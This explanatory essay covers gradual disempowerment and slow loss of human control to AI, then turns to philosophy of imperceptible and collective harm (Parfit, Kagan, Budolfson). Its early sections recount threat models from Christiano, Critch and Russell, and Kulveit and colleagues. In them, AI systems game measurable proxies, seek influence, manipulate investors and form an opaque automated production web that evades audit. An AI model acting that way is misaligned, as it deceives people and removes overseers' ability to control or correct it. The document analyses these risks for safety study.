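# Gradual catastrophes that no one perceives in time: imperceptible harm and slow loss of human control to AI

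## What a gradual catastrophe is and how one could go unnoticed

A gradual catastrophe is a disaster that builds up from many small changes, each too minor to count as a disaster alone. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about one in which people hand the running of their economies, governments and cultures to AI systems a piece at a time, and find out too late that they can't take it back. This could happen without anyone seizing power or any AI system rebelling.

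In a hypothetical example, a town's planning office buys an AI system to draft replies to residents, because replies take ten weeks and the staff hate writing them. It works, and the next year the system also summarises the objections to each building application, which saves the councillors from reading four hundred pages before every meeting. Then it starts to rank the applications, and since the councillors nearly always agree with the ranking, they begin to approve the top thirty as a block. Two experienced planners retire and the town doesn't replace them. The councillors still vote and could legally reject every application, but no one left in the office can explain the ranking or draw up a different one. Each decision had a good reason, and a resident who complained of a loss of control at any of those meetings would have sounded silly.

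One town can hire planners again, but if the same thing happens in thousands of offices, firms and ministries at once, there may be few experienced people left to hire.

### Four ways to miss a harm

Harm can build up without anyone feeling it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, gives the example of lead in food. The amount in any one meal is too small for the eater to notice, but over many meals it can cause a slow accumulation of mental health problems. A change that is too small, on its own, for the affected person to notice is called an imperceptible effect, and the philosopher Derek Parfit built a well-known set of thought experiments around acts with such effects. An imperceptible effect may still be easy to detect once somebody thinks to look. A laboratory can find lead that no eater can taste, which is why regulators test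 food for it.

A harm can also be unattributable, meaning that people feel it, even severely, but cannot trace it to a cause. Critch and Russell tell a fictional story in which employers screen applicants with a free algorithm that predicts whom the police will arrest within the next year. Innocent people who resemble past convicts can't find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm and look harder at the unemployed, and each arrest leads the algorithm to predict more arrests. A man with forty rejection letters feels the harm but sees only forty separate employers. A whole public could be in his position. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a population with "a vague sense that something has gone wrong" and large popular movements for reform that mostly push in the wrong direction.

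In the planning office, by contrast, everyone knew what the software did and what followed from it. They saw no harm because each step brought a benefit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure on the scale of an economy. In what it calls relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off every year, while their share of influence over economic decisions shrinks. Fast growth and excellent statistics can hide the shift. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs, and presumably they would notice that. More information about causes doesn't help people recognize relative disempowerment, since they already have it. They would have to change their minds about what counts as a loss, and they have decent grounds for not doing so, because people hand tasks to machines and specialists all the time and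 usually end up better off.

Other harms are clear to some people but not to those with the power to act. A junior planner may know that the office can no longer work without its software, but have nobody to tell who could change it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a similar problem among experts in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Those who assess discrimination, privacy and misinformation use different frameworks from those who assess catastrophes, and she argues that risks can build up unnoticed in the gaps between the frameworks. AI could widen such gaps. In Christiano's story, investors try to use their profits to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded.

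### Seeing a harm and being able to stop it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if all four of these problems went away and everyone saw what was happening, people might still fail to stop it. In their account, pressures in the economy, the state and the culture reinforce one another, so a government that tries to protect its workers faces companies with ever more money to spend on persuading it not to.

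In October 2026, the reporter Shaun Raviv, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, asked readers to imagine running a company that makes hammers. The owner likes the staff and has known their families for years. Then a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and cheaper, and most customers want the cheapest hammer. So the owner fires everyone and buys the robots too. The owner understands the situation completely but can't change it, because the only alternative to automating is going out of business.

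The fossil fuel industry, which Critch and Russell point to, is a partial precedent. People built it and now find it very difficult to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with the regulators, though few people would call this a failure to notice.

The ability to notice a loss of influence and the ability to reverse it can fail separately. Early warning is very valuable because several remedies may still be available, but none remain after the point of no return, the level of loss after which people can no longer recover their influence.

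### When a slow loss is an existential catastrophe

Many gradual harms are serious without threatening humanity's whole future. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. In a 2019 talk in London, the philosopher Toby Ord gave three examples: extinction, a "world in ruins" where civilisation has collapsed and can never return, and a "world in chains" under a totalitarian regime that lasts indefinitely. People are still alive in the last two, but all three are existential because they are irreversible.

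Nothing in that definition sets a speed. Ord has nevertheless written, in a passage from 2020 that Kasirzadeh quotes, that he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. Kasirzadeh thinks this picture has dominated the discussion of AI, and she separates two hypotheses:

- The decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events, brought on by an AI far more capable than people, that lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential.
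- On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller, less severe disruptions builds up over time and gradually weakens society's resilience, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which there is no recovery.

She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. By then AI-made propaganda has polluted public debate, attackers can break in through household devices, surveillance has eroded trust and rights, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who already distrust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In a society this weakened, even a modest shock might have the same effect. People would remember the attack, but on her account the preceding years of damage made the collapse possible.

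Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has carried on. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and daily life everywhere. This only partly answers the objection, because the pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly but not that the damage would be permanent, and a collapse is existential only if it is permanent. She also considers the objection that a build-up of many small disruptions is too complex to track. She answers that the complexity is a reason to monitor how harms combine, though she concedes that the monitoring systems still need a lot of development.

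Ord and Kasirzadeh disagree less than they seem to, because her path still ends in a dramatic event, which Ord could call the decisive one. Even a loss that doesn't end in a crash might have a decisive moment, when it passes the point of no return, though nothing may seem to happen that day. Christiano describes a possibility that is more worrying for anyone watching for a catastrophe, in which there may never be a distinct point at which most people agree that things have gone wrong. Kasirzadeh's collapse would be obvious, though only when it was too late, whereas in Christiano's version people might keep waiting for a clear warning and never get one.

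Whether a comfortable loss of influence fits the definition is debatable. Kulveit and colleagues say it does, for two reasons. First, humanity would lose the ability to direct resources toward goals of its own choosing, which they regard as an enormous loss of potential even if living standards never fell. Second, the comfort might not last, because people with too little influence could eventually fail to secure food, energy or their own survival. For a reader who believes that living well is most of what matters, the argument depends almost entirely on the second reason, which is a prediction about how economies and states would treat people they no longer needed.

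### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted possible disasters into four kinds, including "bangs" and "whimpers". A bang is a relatively sudden extinction. In a whimper, a civilisation far more capable than ours arises, then changes gradually but irrevocably until the things we value have vanished or nearly vanished. His main example was evolutionary competition that erodes humanity's core values over a possibly very long time. Despite that timescale, he thought whimpers should concern people now as well as later generations, because choices made soon might determine which path civilisation takes, and the only feasible way to avoid a whimper might be never to start the process.

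Bostrom also suspected that people judge a scenario's likelihood by how familiar it is from films and novels, and so overrate the ones that make a good story. He called this the good-story bias. His example of a dull scenario was a sudden extinction with no heroes, but a decline spread over decades seems at least as hard to make into a good story, so people may underrate it too.

Christiano's post of March 2019 described a whimper much closer to the present. He began with the gap between what people want and what they can measure. For example, they want less crime but measure reported crimes, and they want control over resources but measure wealth on paper. Machine learning improves a system by trial and error against a score, so it is much better at pursuing what can be measured. He predicted that corporations, police forces and legislatures would pursue such scores ever more effectively,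 until human intentions no longer steered society. The police, for instance, would reduce complaints by suppressing them. This would be hard to notice, largely because the figures people would check to see whether things were going well are the ones the systems have learned to improve. He expected people to get richer for a while, and educated people to disagree sincerely about whether the situation was good or bad.

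He paired this story with a faster one, "going out with a bang", in which AI systems that seek influence make themselves useful until society could no longer survive all of them failing at once. He also warned that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely".

In 2023, Critch and Russell published a story about what they called the production web. Companies adopt software to advise managers, who discover that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that automate further move faster and sell more cheaply, so those that insist on human workers fall behind. Average quality of life improves in almost every country, and many people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. In time, a group of fully automated companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing trade mainly with one another and need nothing from outside. The web then becomes harmful,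 but people find the change hard to notice. Auditors learn little because they can find few records that a person could read, and even the companies' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or just appeasing it. Eventually everyone is certain that the firms aren't serving humanity, but by then people depend on the web for their basic needs and can't shut it down. Critch and Russell classified the story as "diffusion of responsibility" because no single company created the danger.

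Kulveit and colleagues named the idea "gradual disempowerment" in January 2025. The term means a step-by-step loss of people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in their roles, without a sudden takeover. Earlier accounts of the idea were mostly stories. Their paper made the general argument that these institutions have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run them, and that capable AI would remove that need.

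By October 2026 the subject had reached general news coverage. CBS News quoted Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks progress in AI-driven robotics, as putting gradual disempowerment at the very top of his list of concerns. He considers it as worrying as engineered pandemics and more destructive cyberattacks, and he thought most people had not yet taken in the possibility that AI could take over simply by doing its job of automating things. Press attention is relevant to the fourth way of missing a harm because it brings a specialist worry to voters and officials, but it isn't evidence that the process is under way. The older works don't provide that evidence either, because they are arguments and invented scenarios, though they do describe in some detail what to look for.

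### The judgements to make, in order

Anyone who hopes to catch a gradual loss in time has to ask first whether an effect no one can feel is a harm at all, because if it isn't, there is nothing to catch. The second question is whether any single step makes a difference, or whether every council and company can truthfully say that its own decision changed nothing. The third is whether small losses of control add up, cancel out, or level off at a tolerable point, and answering it takes an argument.

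The remaining questions are practical. We need to know why people miss slow change and what makes them see it. We also need to know which quantities would reveal a loss of influence, and what reference level to compare them with, since slow decline looks normal when the reference level moves with recent experience. Once there are figures, someone has to tell a trend from noise, separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in the same years, and then judge the evidence gathered so far by those standards. Someone also has to decide when to stop, allowing for the time a response takes to work and for a point of no return that nobody may be able to see. The last question is who should act when no single step is to blame.

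## Deciding whether an effect no one can feel is a harm

People often defend a small act by saying that nobody could tell the difference. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that this defence can fail even when the claim is true. The hard cases are those in which the person never notices any effect of the act. Parfit set aside unattributable harms, such as a fatal cancer caused by radiation the victim never knew about, because no one doubts that those are harms.

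### The wounded men and the torturers

In one of Parfit's cases, adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert in painful thirst. A thousand other people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, and a driver will share it equally among the men, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Parfit stipulated that the water would do nothing for the men's health, so that the only possible benefit was relief from a feeling, the kind of benefit one would most expect to exist only if people feel it. He also supposed that a hundred people have already poured in their pints, enough to give each man a tenth of a pint. A man can tell a thousandth of a pint from nothing, but he can't detect another thousandth once he has a tenth.

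The other nine hundred should obviously give their water. But anyone who thinks that an unnoticeable effect can't be a reason to act has to say that none of them has a reason to give, so the men would stay thirsty. It doesn't help to say that each giver provides one man with a whole pint, because if one giver kept their pint, all thousand men would get very slightly less and none would go without.

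Parfit's other cases apply the same arithmetic to pain. In the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each, and every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's instrument a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but by the end he is in severe pain. In the Harmless Torturers, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. Every victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers as much as before, but no torturer has made any victim feel worse.

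A Harmless Torturer has two excuses, and each rests on one of five mistakes Parfit identified in what he called moral mathematics. One excuse is that nobody felt what he did. This rests on the fifth mistake, the belief that an act can't be right or wrong because of its effects on people if none of them could ever notice those effects. The other is that he should be judged only by the difference he made himself. This rests on the second mistake, the belief that when an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only that act's own effects count. Parfit illustrated the second mistake with two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. He counted an act as harming someone only if that person would have come to less harm without it. Neither gunman harms the man by that test, so if only single acts count, neither does anything wrong.

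Very small but noticeable effects raise the same problem. Parfit imagined a lake where each fisherman takes as much as he can, because his catch makes only a trivial difference to any of the others. After a few seasons, none of them can feed his children. Parfit thought this excuse was reasonable when people lived in small communities, where anyone who did great harm gave somebody a serious complaint. Now a person can have tiny effects on millions of people, none of whom has much to complain about.

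### How a thousand unnoticed steps add up

Suppose a victim can feel a difference between two levels of pain only when at least twenty turns of the switch separate them. He can't tell turn 500 from turn 501, but he can tell 500 from 520. If someone asks him after every turn whether he feels worse than a moment ago, he will honestly answer no a thousand times and finish the day in severe pain. If someone asks him once, in the evening, whether he feels worse than he did in the morning, he will say yes. All of these answers are true, because each of the thousand questions compares levels too close for him to tell apart, while the evening question compares levels a thousand turns apart. Shelly Kagan and Julia Nefsky disagree about whether some particular turn must change the answer. Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" case has the same structure, except that the person chooses each step himself.

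The real puzzle begins when we go from "he can't feel that it is worse" to "it isn't worse". Parfit showed that two plausible beliefs about pain can't both be true:

- A person's pain can't get better or worse by an amount too small for that person to notice.
- "At least as bad as" is transitive for pain. If Tuesday's pain is at least as bad as Monday's, and Wednesday's at least as bad as Tuesday's, then Wednesday's is at least as bad as Monday's.

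Once a hundred people have each given a pint of water for the wounded men, one more pint makes no difference that any man can notice. By the first belief, then, a man's thirst with 101 pints in the cart is at least as bad as it was with 100. The same holds for 102 pints compared with 101, and so on up to 1,000. By the second belief, these nine hundred comparisons together imply that a man who drinks a whole pint is at least as thirsty as a man who drinks a tenth of one. This is absurd, so we must reject one of the beliefs.

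Parfit gave up the first. In his view a pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more or more strongly wants it to stop, and he thought that someone could mind a pain slightly more without noticing the change. People make small errors in reporting their other experiences, and they could make them about pain too. Someone who can't accept this has to give up transitivity instead, and say that no single turn of the switch makes the pain worse although a thousand turns make it very much worse. The Harmless Torturers act wrongly on either view, but the explanation of why is different.

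### If each torturer does a little harm

If pain can get worse unnoticed, each torturer makes a thousand people suffer slightly more, and these increases add up to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one person. So he is acting just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days. Parfit also applied this reasoning to ordinary life. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a hundred people by twenty seconds each, or a thousand people by two seconds each. Either way, other people lose 2,000 seconds, more than half an hour, and he may have saved himself much less.

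Someone who looks for harm on this basis needs a measurement finer than the victims' own reports. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agreed with Parfit that these acts can be wrong but thought that he had made such measurement impossible. If people can be mistaken about their own pain, it is hard to see what would show that a pain had got slightly worse. Repeated choices could provide a partial answer. Suppose that victims say they can't tell two levels of pain apart, but over many hundreds of trials choose the lower level a little more often than chance would predict. That would be some evidence that they mind the higher level more, but it would be indirect, and Parfit offered nothing like it.

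Shrader-Frechette, writing after the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal, preferred not to define harm by felt pain. She complained that examples about torturers and thirsty men are poor models for cases in which people breathe in a painless dose of a dangerous chemical. She proposed keeping the rule that every harm must be detectable, but counting what instruments can detect as well as what people can feel. A shock that the victim doesn't feel still changes something in the body, perhaps only at the level of molecules, and may raise the chance of pain or damage later. To her, raising that chance is already a harm. She cited an estimate that one rad of radiation, a unit of absorbed dose, causes about 0.0002 cancers. At that rate, we would expect one extra cancer among 5,000 people who each received one rad, though none of them felt anything.

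This is a great improvement for anyone who has to find a harm, because they can use instruments and medical records instead of trying to measure how much someone minds a pain. It doesn't fully answer Parfit, who stipulated that his wounded men gain nothing from the water except relief. Measuring a change also doesn't show that it is bad. Nobody can tell that one altered cell matters by looking at it. Researchers learn that from what many doses do to many people, so even someone who wants to measure single effects has to study many of them.

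Sometimes even measurement can't reveal a harm. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, retells an argument by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a company that dumps toxic waste in a lake. Suppose that 5% of the people nearby later develop a cancer that affects 3% of the general population. Two in five of the local cases are then probably due to the waste, although no patient can know whether theirs is one of them. Now suppose that the waste raises the rate of some cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%. This increase is within normal variation, so counting patients can't reveal it, but laboratory evidence might still give good reason to believe it. Hansson adds that the company had treated the waste before dumping it, and that untreated waste would have caused equally many cases of a very rare cancer, which doctors would have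 traced at once. The treatment hid the harm, but it would be strange to say that it made the dumping any less wrong. These patients do feel their illness, but the same reasoning applies to effects that no one feels. If a method is too coarse to detect an effect, failing to detect it is weak evidence that the effect is harmless.

### If only the torturers together do harm

Someone who still believes that an unnoticed change can't make a pain worse has to say that no Harmless Torturer harms anyone by himself. Parfit replies that such a person can still say the torturers harm the victims together. On this view, each acts wrongly because he knows that he belongs to a group whose acts together cause great suffering, and that enough of the others will act.

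He tested the two explanations on a case he called the Single Torturer. One morning only one torturer comes to work. Each of the thousand victims is already in pain from natural causes, about as much as five hundred turns of the switch would produce. The torturer presses his button once, which affects every victim exactly as the five hundred and first turn would. If he does something wrong, the reason can't be what a group does, because he acts alone. If he does nothing wrong, the explanation that counts each torturer's own small harms must also fail for the Harmless Torturers, because each of their acts has the same effects as his.

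Parfit changed his mind about which explanation to use. In 1984 he was inclined to think that the Single Torturer acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed, so he recommended the group explanation as less controversial. By the 1987 reprint, as McMahan notes in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021), he preferred to appeal to single acts, and he was asking how it could matter morally whether someone produces bad effects jointly with other people or with nature. He had called it a mistake to ignore the effects of what people together do, but in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine", because we never need to appeal to those effects. *Thought experiment 11*, a magazine column by Edmonds (2025), still presents the group explanation as Parfit's answer.

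One reason to be wary of this explanation is that it also raises a problem about transitivity. *The paradox of group beneficence* (1991) argues that if people should join whichever group does the most good together, in cases where single benefits are imperceptible, then either every outcome is less beneficial than itself or "less beneficial than" isn't transitive. Few people would accept the first, and having to give up transitivity is a serious drawback for an explanation that Parfit had recommended as the less controversial one.

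It is also hard to say who is in the group. Parfit proposed the smallest group of whom it is true that, if they had all acted differently, no one would have come to harm. He chose the smallest group to exclude bystanders. If both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, the man would be alive, but Astaire didn't help to kill him. But the rule doesn't always pick out one group. If four people standing on a platform are enough to raise a lift full of trapped miners, and five stand on it, any two of the five could have doomed the miners by staying away.

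Petersson doubts that the group does the harm at all, at least in the shooting. The smallest change that would prevent the pair of shots is the removal of one shot, and the man would still have died from the other. By Parfit's own test, then, the pair doesn't harm him either. Petersson instead looks at how each act is connected to the death. Each shot started a process that would have killed the man even without the other. That tendency can make the shot wrong, and it is also the reason for counting the shot as a member of the set. Merely belonging to a group doesn't make a person guilty. On this reading, someone who makes the second mistake counts only the difference an act made and ignores every other way it can contribute to a harm.

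His example is the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland. Perhaps so many boats were fishing that the cod would have disappeared just as fast if any one of them had stayed in port. Every crew that caught cod was still among those responsible, whether or not the crews shared a plan or a union.

Someone looking for harm therefore has to start with the large effect and trace it back to all the acts that contributed, including acts by people who never met, rather than measure more finely. Reviewers who assess each act separately can be right about every one and still miss the combined harm. Shrader-Frechette pointed out that tracing harm this way is difficult in practice because each contributor can reply that the other acts never happened or were unlikely. About 400,000 American servicemen were exposed to fallout from nuclear weapons tests between 1951 and 1962, and by her account the courts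 had awarded benefits to only ten, because claimants struggled to prove that all the exposures needed for visible damage had occurred. A Michigan court faced a similar problem with the drug diethylstilbestrol. No one could establish which company's doses had injured which victim, so the court held every manufacturer liable in proportion to its share of the state's market.

### Whether the small harms fall on the same people

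McMahan thinks that both of Parfit's explanations leave something out. To avoid the argument over imperceptible pain, he changes the cases so that each shock causes eight hours of pain that the victim can barely feel. He then imagines a thousand people he calls the Inflictors, who each give one such shock to a thousand different victims, so that a million people have a slightly annoying day. Each Inflictor causes the same total pain as each Harmless Torturer, but what she does is far less serious. It would still be less serious, he thinks, if she had five thousand victims, so the total can't be what makes the Harmless Torturers so bad.

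On his view, an act that adds to a person's harm should be judged by how great that person's total harm is. A Harmless Torturer adds a tiny pain to agony. The Single Torturer acts just as wrongly, because it makes no difference whether the rest of the agony comes from colleagues, from strangers he has never spoken to, or from 999 insect bites. Edmonds describes another case, which casts doubt on simply adding up small harms to different people. An engineer broadcasting the World Cup falls under the transmitter and receives repeated electric shocks, and freeing him would mean interrupting the match for half an hour. Most people would free him, even with billions watching.

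If the commuter delays a thousand people by two seconds each and nobody else drives, he is like an Inflictor, and the total of 2,000 seconds makes him look worse than he is. If everyone drives, the same people lose two seconds again and again until they are late every day, and each driver adds to a serious loss. A total over the whole population doesn't distinguish these situations, so anyone looking for harm also has to find out how much each person is already losing from every source.

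McMahan mainly asks how much force someone may use to stop a person who does tiny harms to many. He assumes one may kill an old-style torturer if nothing else will save the victim. With a Harmless Torturer, the answer depends on how many others will be stopped too. If a rescuer can stop only one, she might be justified in breaking his fingers but not in killing him, because each victim would still suffer 999 of the thousand pains. If she must kill either all thousand or none, she may kill them all. If she can kill any number, killing ten would achieve too little to justify their deaths, and killing the last few would be excessive because by then they would be no worse than a nuisance. In between, killing one fewer always seems better, since one more death brings only trivial relief. But repeating that reasoning leads to killing nobody and leaving the victims in agony, so McMahan refuses to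 follow it. He thinks a wide range of numbers is permissible and none of them is best.

Some philosophers told McMahan that no Harmless Torturer could ever be liable to be killed, because trivial pains don't add up to anything that would justify it. He replies that the old-style torturers could then escape liability by rewiring their buttons, while doing just as much damage as before. But he admits that dividing up the harm can sometimes protect people from being liable to be killed, even when any one of them could rightly have been killed for inflicting all of it alone. If a thousand people each add one tiny pain to the agony of a single victim, killing them all would take away 30,000 to 50,000 years of life to spare one person eight hours of torture, and he can't believe that this would be proportionate.

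## Deciding whether one small step makes a difference

A Harmless Torturer can say that one press of his button changes nothing, whatever the others do, so he has no reason to hold back. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, describes two ways to answer him. We can deny that his press makes no difference, or we can agree and look for a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on making a difference, such as fairness or membership of a group. Parfit gave the second kind of answer when he appealed to what the torturers do together. The first would be simpler, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks it is correct.

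### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a village that lives off the fish in a small lake. Taking one extra fish usually doesn't matter, because the rest will breed and replace it, but at some unknown point taking one more makes the stock crash. This is a triggering case, in which one act in a series crosses a threshold and causes the harm. Almost everyone who overfished can say he probably didn't cause the crash, but he can't be certain, and Kagan thinks the uncertainty is enough to condemn the act.

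Suppose that every T-th act in a series sets off a harm as large as T separate harms of size h. A person who has no idea how close the next threshold is has a 1 in T chance of crossing it. To get the expected harm of an act, we multiply each harm it might do by the probability that it does it, and add up the results. Here that gives

expected harm = (1/T) × (T × h) = h

Nobody has to know T, the spacing between thresholds, to work out the expected harm of an act. If the thresholds are further apart, each act is less likely to cross one but does proportionately more harm when it does, so T cancels out.

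Kagan's main example is buying a chicken. A butcher orders a new crate of 25 birds whenever he has sold 25. A customer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised and slaughtered, an expected harm of one chicken's suffering. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the customer enjoys eating it, so the purchase has a bad expected result even though it has no effect 24 times out of 25. In reality the butcher orders from a supplier, who orders from a farm that may add a thousand birds at a time. This makes the threshold T larger but leaves the expected harm the same.

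Suppose a butcher orders one crate of chickens for every 25 he sells in a day, and each customer buys one chicken. A customer makes a difference to the order only if the day's total is a multiple of 25. If the shop sells exactly 25 chickens, all 25 customers make a difference, not just the last, because the butcher would not have ordered the crate if any one of them had stayed at home. If it sells 67, none of them does, including the 50th, because the butcher would also have ordered two crates after 66 sales. A customer who knows nothing about the total should put the chance of making a difference at 1 in 25.

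Kagan accepts an exception. Suppose a customer has proof that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The expected harm of his purchase is then zero, so someone who cares only about effects has no objection to it.

### When the threshold is known to be far away

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that in practice we often know nearly as much as the customer who got the phone call. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and a neighbour burns the rest. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would produce 5,000 extra shirts, but one more purchase crosses it only if exactly 18,000 other shirts sell that month. For the expected effect to be about one shirt, the chance of that would have to be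 about 1 in 5,000, and Richard's records show that it is far smaller.

If monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other shirts sell is about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of a purchase is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. This rough estimate depends heavily on the curve being right. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this month is unlike all the others, and sales could then be anything up to 50,000, the expected effect rises to about a ten-thousandth of a shirt, more than a thousand times as much. The effect is still tiny, but nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the buyer has misunderstood Richard's business.

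The general formula is therefore

expected harm = p × H

where p is the probability that this act crosses a threshold and H is the harm that crossing it does. Kagan's 1/T is the right value of p only for someone who has no evidence about the distance.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains are full of buffers like Richard's spare shirts. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog food makers, and ranchers respond to bad prices by feeding their cattle less. He also denies that a larger harm always makes up for a smaller chance of causing it. Even if one purchase increased the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would raise hardly any more cattle. Chappell notes in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that Nefsky has since used Budolfson's point about buffers in her own case against relying on expected value.

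One of Budolfson's examples is less convincing. He says that turning off the lights at home has essentially no effect on how much power the plants produce, partly because the saving is lost to rounding when the company adds up its meter readings. But rounding creates thresholds too. If the company rounds to the nearest thousand units, a saving of one unit has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the total by a thousand, as in Kagan's case.

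Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds further apart but don't remove them. To conclude that a purchase has almost no expected effect, a shopper would need to know roughly where the thresholds are and how many other people will buy. Budolfson stipulates both facts in Richard's case. Hedden thinks even industry experts don't know them for chickens, especially since the relevant effects include those in later years, when lower profits may persuade some farmers to leave the business. He also points out that an expected effect well below one chicken can still matter. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, one hundredth of a chicken would be enough.

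I find Hedden more convincing about chickens and Budolfson more convincing about Richard.

Richard sets his own margin and can keep it far from his usual sales, but thousands of independent farmers and shops have no such plan. Elections fall between these two cases, because voters can learn from polls roughly how close the result will be.

### Whether some turn of the switch has to hurt

The Harmless Torturers are a harder case for Kagan, because the current rises in steps too small to feel and there may be no point at which sudden harm occurs. Parfit answered that pain can get worse without the victim noticing. Kagan finds that hard to believe, since what is bad about pain is how it feels. On his view, if no turn of the switch changes how the victim feels, the probability of crossing a threshold is zero, and so is the expected harm. He therefore argues that such a case is impossible.

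Suppose we ask the victim at every level of current whether he is in pain. With the current off he says no, and after a thousand turns he says yes. If each level felt exactly like the one before, he would have to say no every time. So at least one level must feel different from the one before.

The change may be very slight. The victim might start to hesitate, or report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. He might also miss a difference between two neighbouring levels when he compares them directly, but find it by comparing each with a third. The victim in the previous section feels a difference only between levels at least twenty turns apart, so he can't tell turn 519 from turn 520. But he can tell turn 520 from turn 500, and he can't do the same with turn 519. If his limit is always exactly twenty, he can find a difference this way at every turn from the twentieth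 onwards.

Nefsky published a reply in the same year, which Spiekermann (2014) illustrates in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* with a victim who answers two questions at each turn. When asked whether the pain feels just as it did at the last turn, he always says yes. When asked whether he is in pain, he says no up to some turn and yes after it. These answers are consistent, because the change in his second answer doesn't imply that he could feel any difference between the two turns.

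Nefsky also objects that Kagan treats a very old puzzle as if it were a simple disproof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains the puzzle with a heap of wheat. One grain isn't a heap, and it seems that adding a single grain can never turn a non-heap into a heap, yet enough grains do make a heap. The puzzle arises because "heap" has no clear boundary. "In pain" may be vague in the same way. If so, there may be no turn at which the pain starts, and the torturers would be a non-triggering case, in which no single act makes the difference between harm and no harm.

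This is a good objection to Kagan's argument, but it excuses a torturer less than it seems to. Hedden points out that the degree of the victim's pain matters, as well as whether the victim's state counts as painful. A turn can make the pain slightly worse without crossing the vague boundary of what counts as painful. Chappell's *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the similar view that either many acts each do a little harm or a few do a lot, and that the expected harm is much the same in both cases.

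Hedden argues that "exactly as painful as" must be transitive, like "exactly as tall as", so some turn must change how painful the victim's state is. Being unable to tell two levels of pain apart isn't transitive. Two objects can differ in temperature even when a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Spiekermann would answer that pain is unlike temperature because the harm lies in the experience, and "feels the same as" can fail to be transitive. They agree about what the victim can detect but disagree about whether his pain can change when he can't detect the change, which is the choice Parfit left us with.

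### Harm out of nothing

Regan (2000), in *Perceiving Imperceptible Harms*, argues against the claim that a series of changes can make things worse even if no single change makes them better or worse. He calls this the "ex nihilo" claim, because the harm would have to come from nothing. If it were true, people could each choose the act with the best effects, make no mistake, and still end up with a worse result than they needed to. Regan denies that such cases are possible, and says that Quinn's self-torturer does not prove otherwise.

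Chappell (2021), in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, thinks that people believe in such cases because of one or more of these mistakes:

- They treat a tiny chance of a huge effect as no chance at all.
- They say that a system doesn't respond to small changes, though it responds to large ones and enough small changes make a large one.
- They generalise from the first step. The first turn of the switch is painless, but the nine hundredth may not be.
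- They mistake a vague word for a vague fact. It may be unclear when a fish stock stops being "healthy", but the number of fish is perfectly definite.
- They confuse luck with vagueness. The number of fish that a lake can lose may depend on the weather, but in any given year some number is still one too many.

The list is useful against careless excuses, but it doesn't refute Budolfson's argument, because a buyer can multiply a very small probability by 5,000 shirts and get a very small number without rounding anything to zero.

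Zach Barnett's 2018 argument doesn't rely on a victim's reports. Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson set it out and then try to improve it in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions* (2021). Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop of water, the canteen on the second holds two, and so on up to 10,000 drops. The traveller at the bottom suggests that she go to the top and everyone else move down a step. Each of the others would lose one drop. If one drop can never affect anyone's suffering, none of them would be worse off, while she would gain almost a whole canteen, so the move should reduce the total suffering. But the same canteens would still go to the same number of equally thirsty people, so the total can't fall. After 10,000 such moves everyone would be back where they started, supposedly with less suffering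 after each move.

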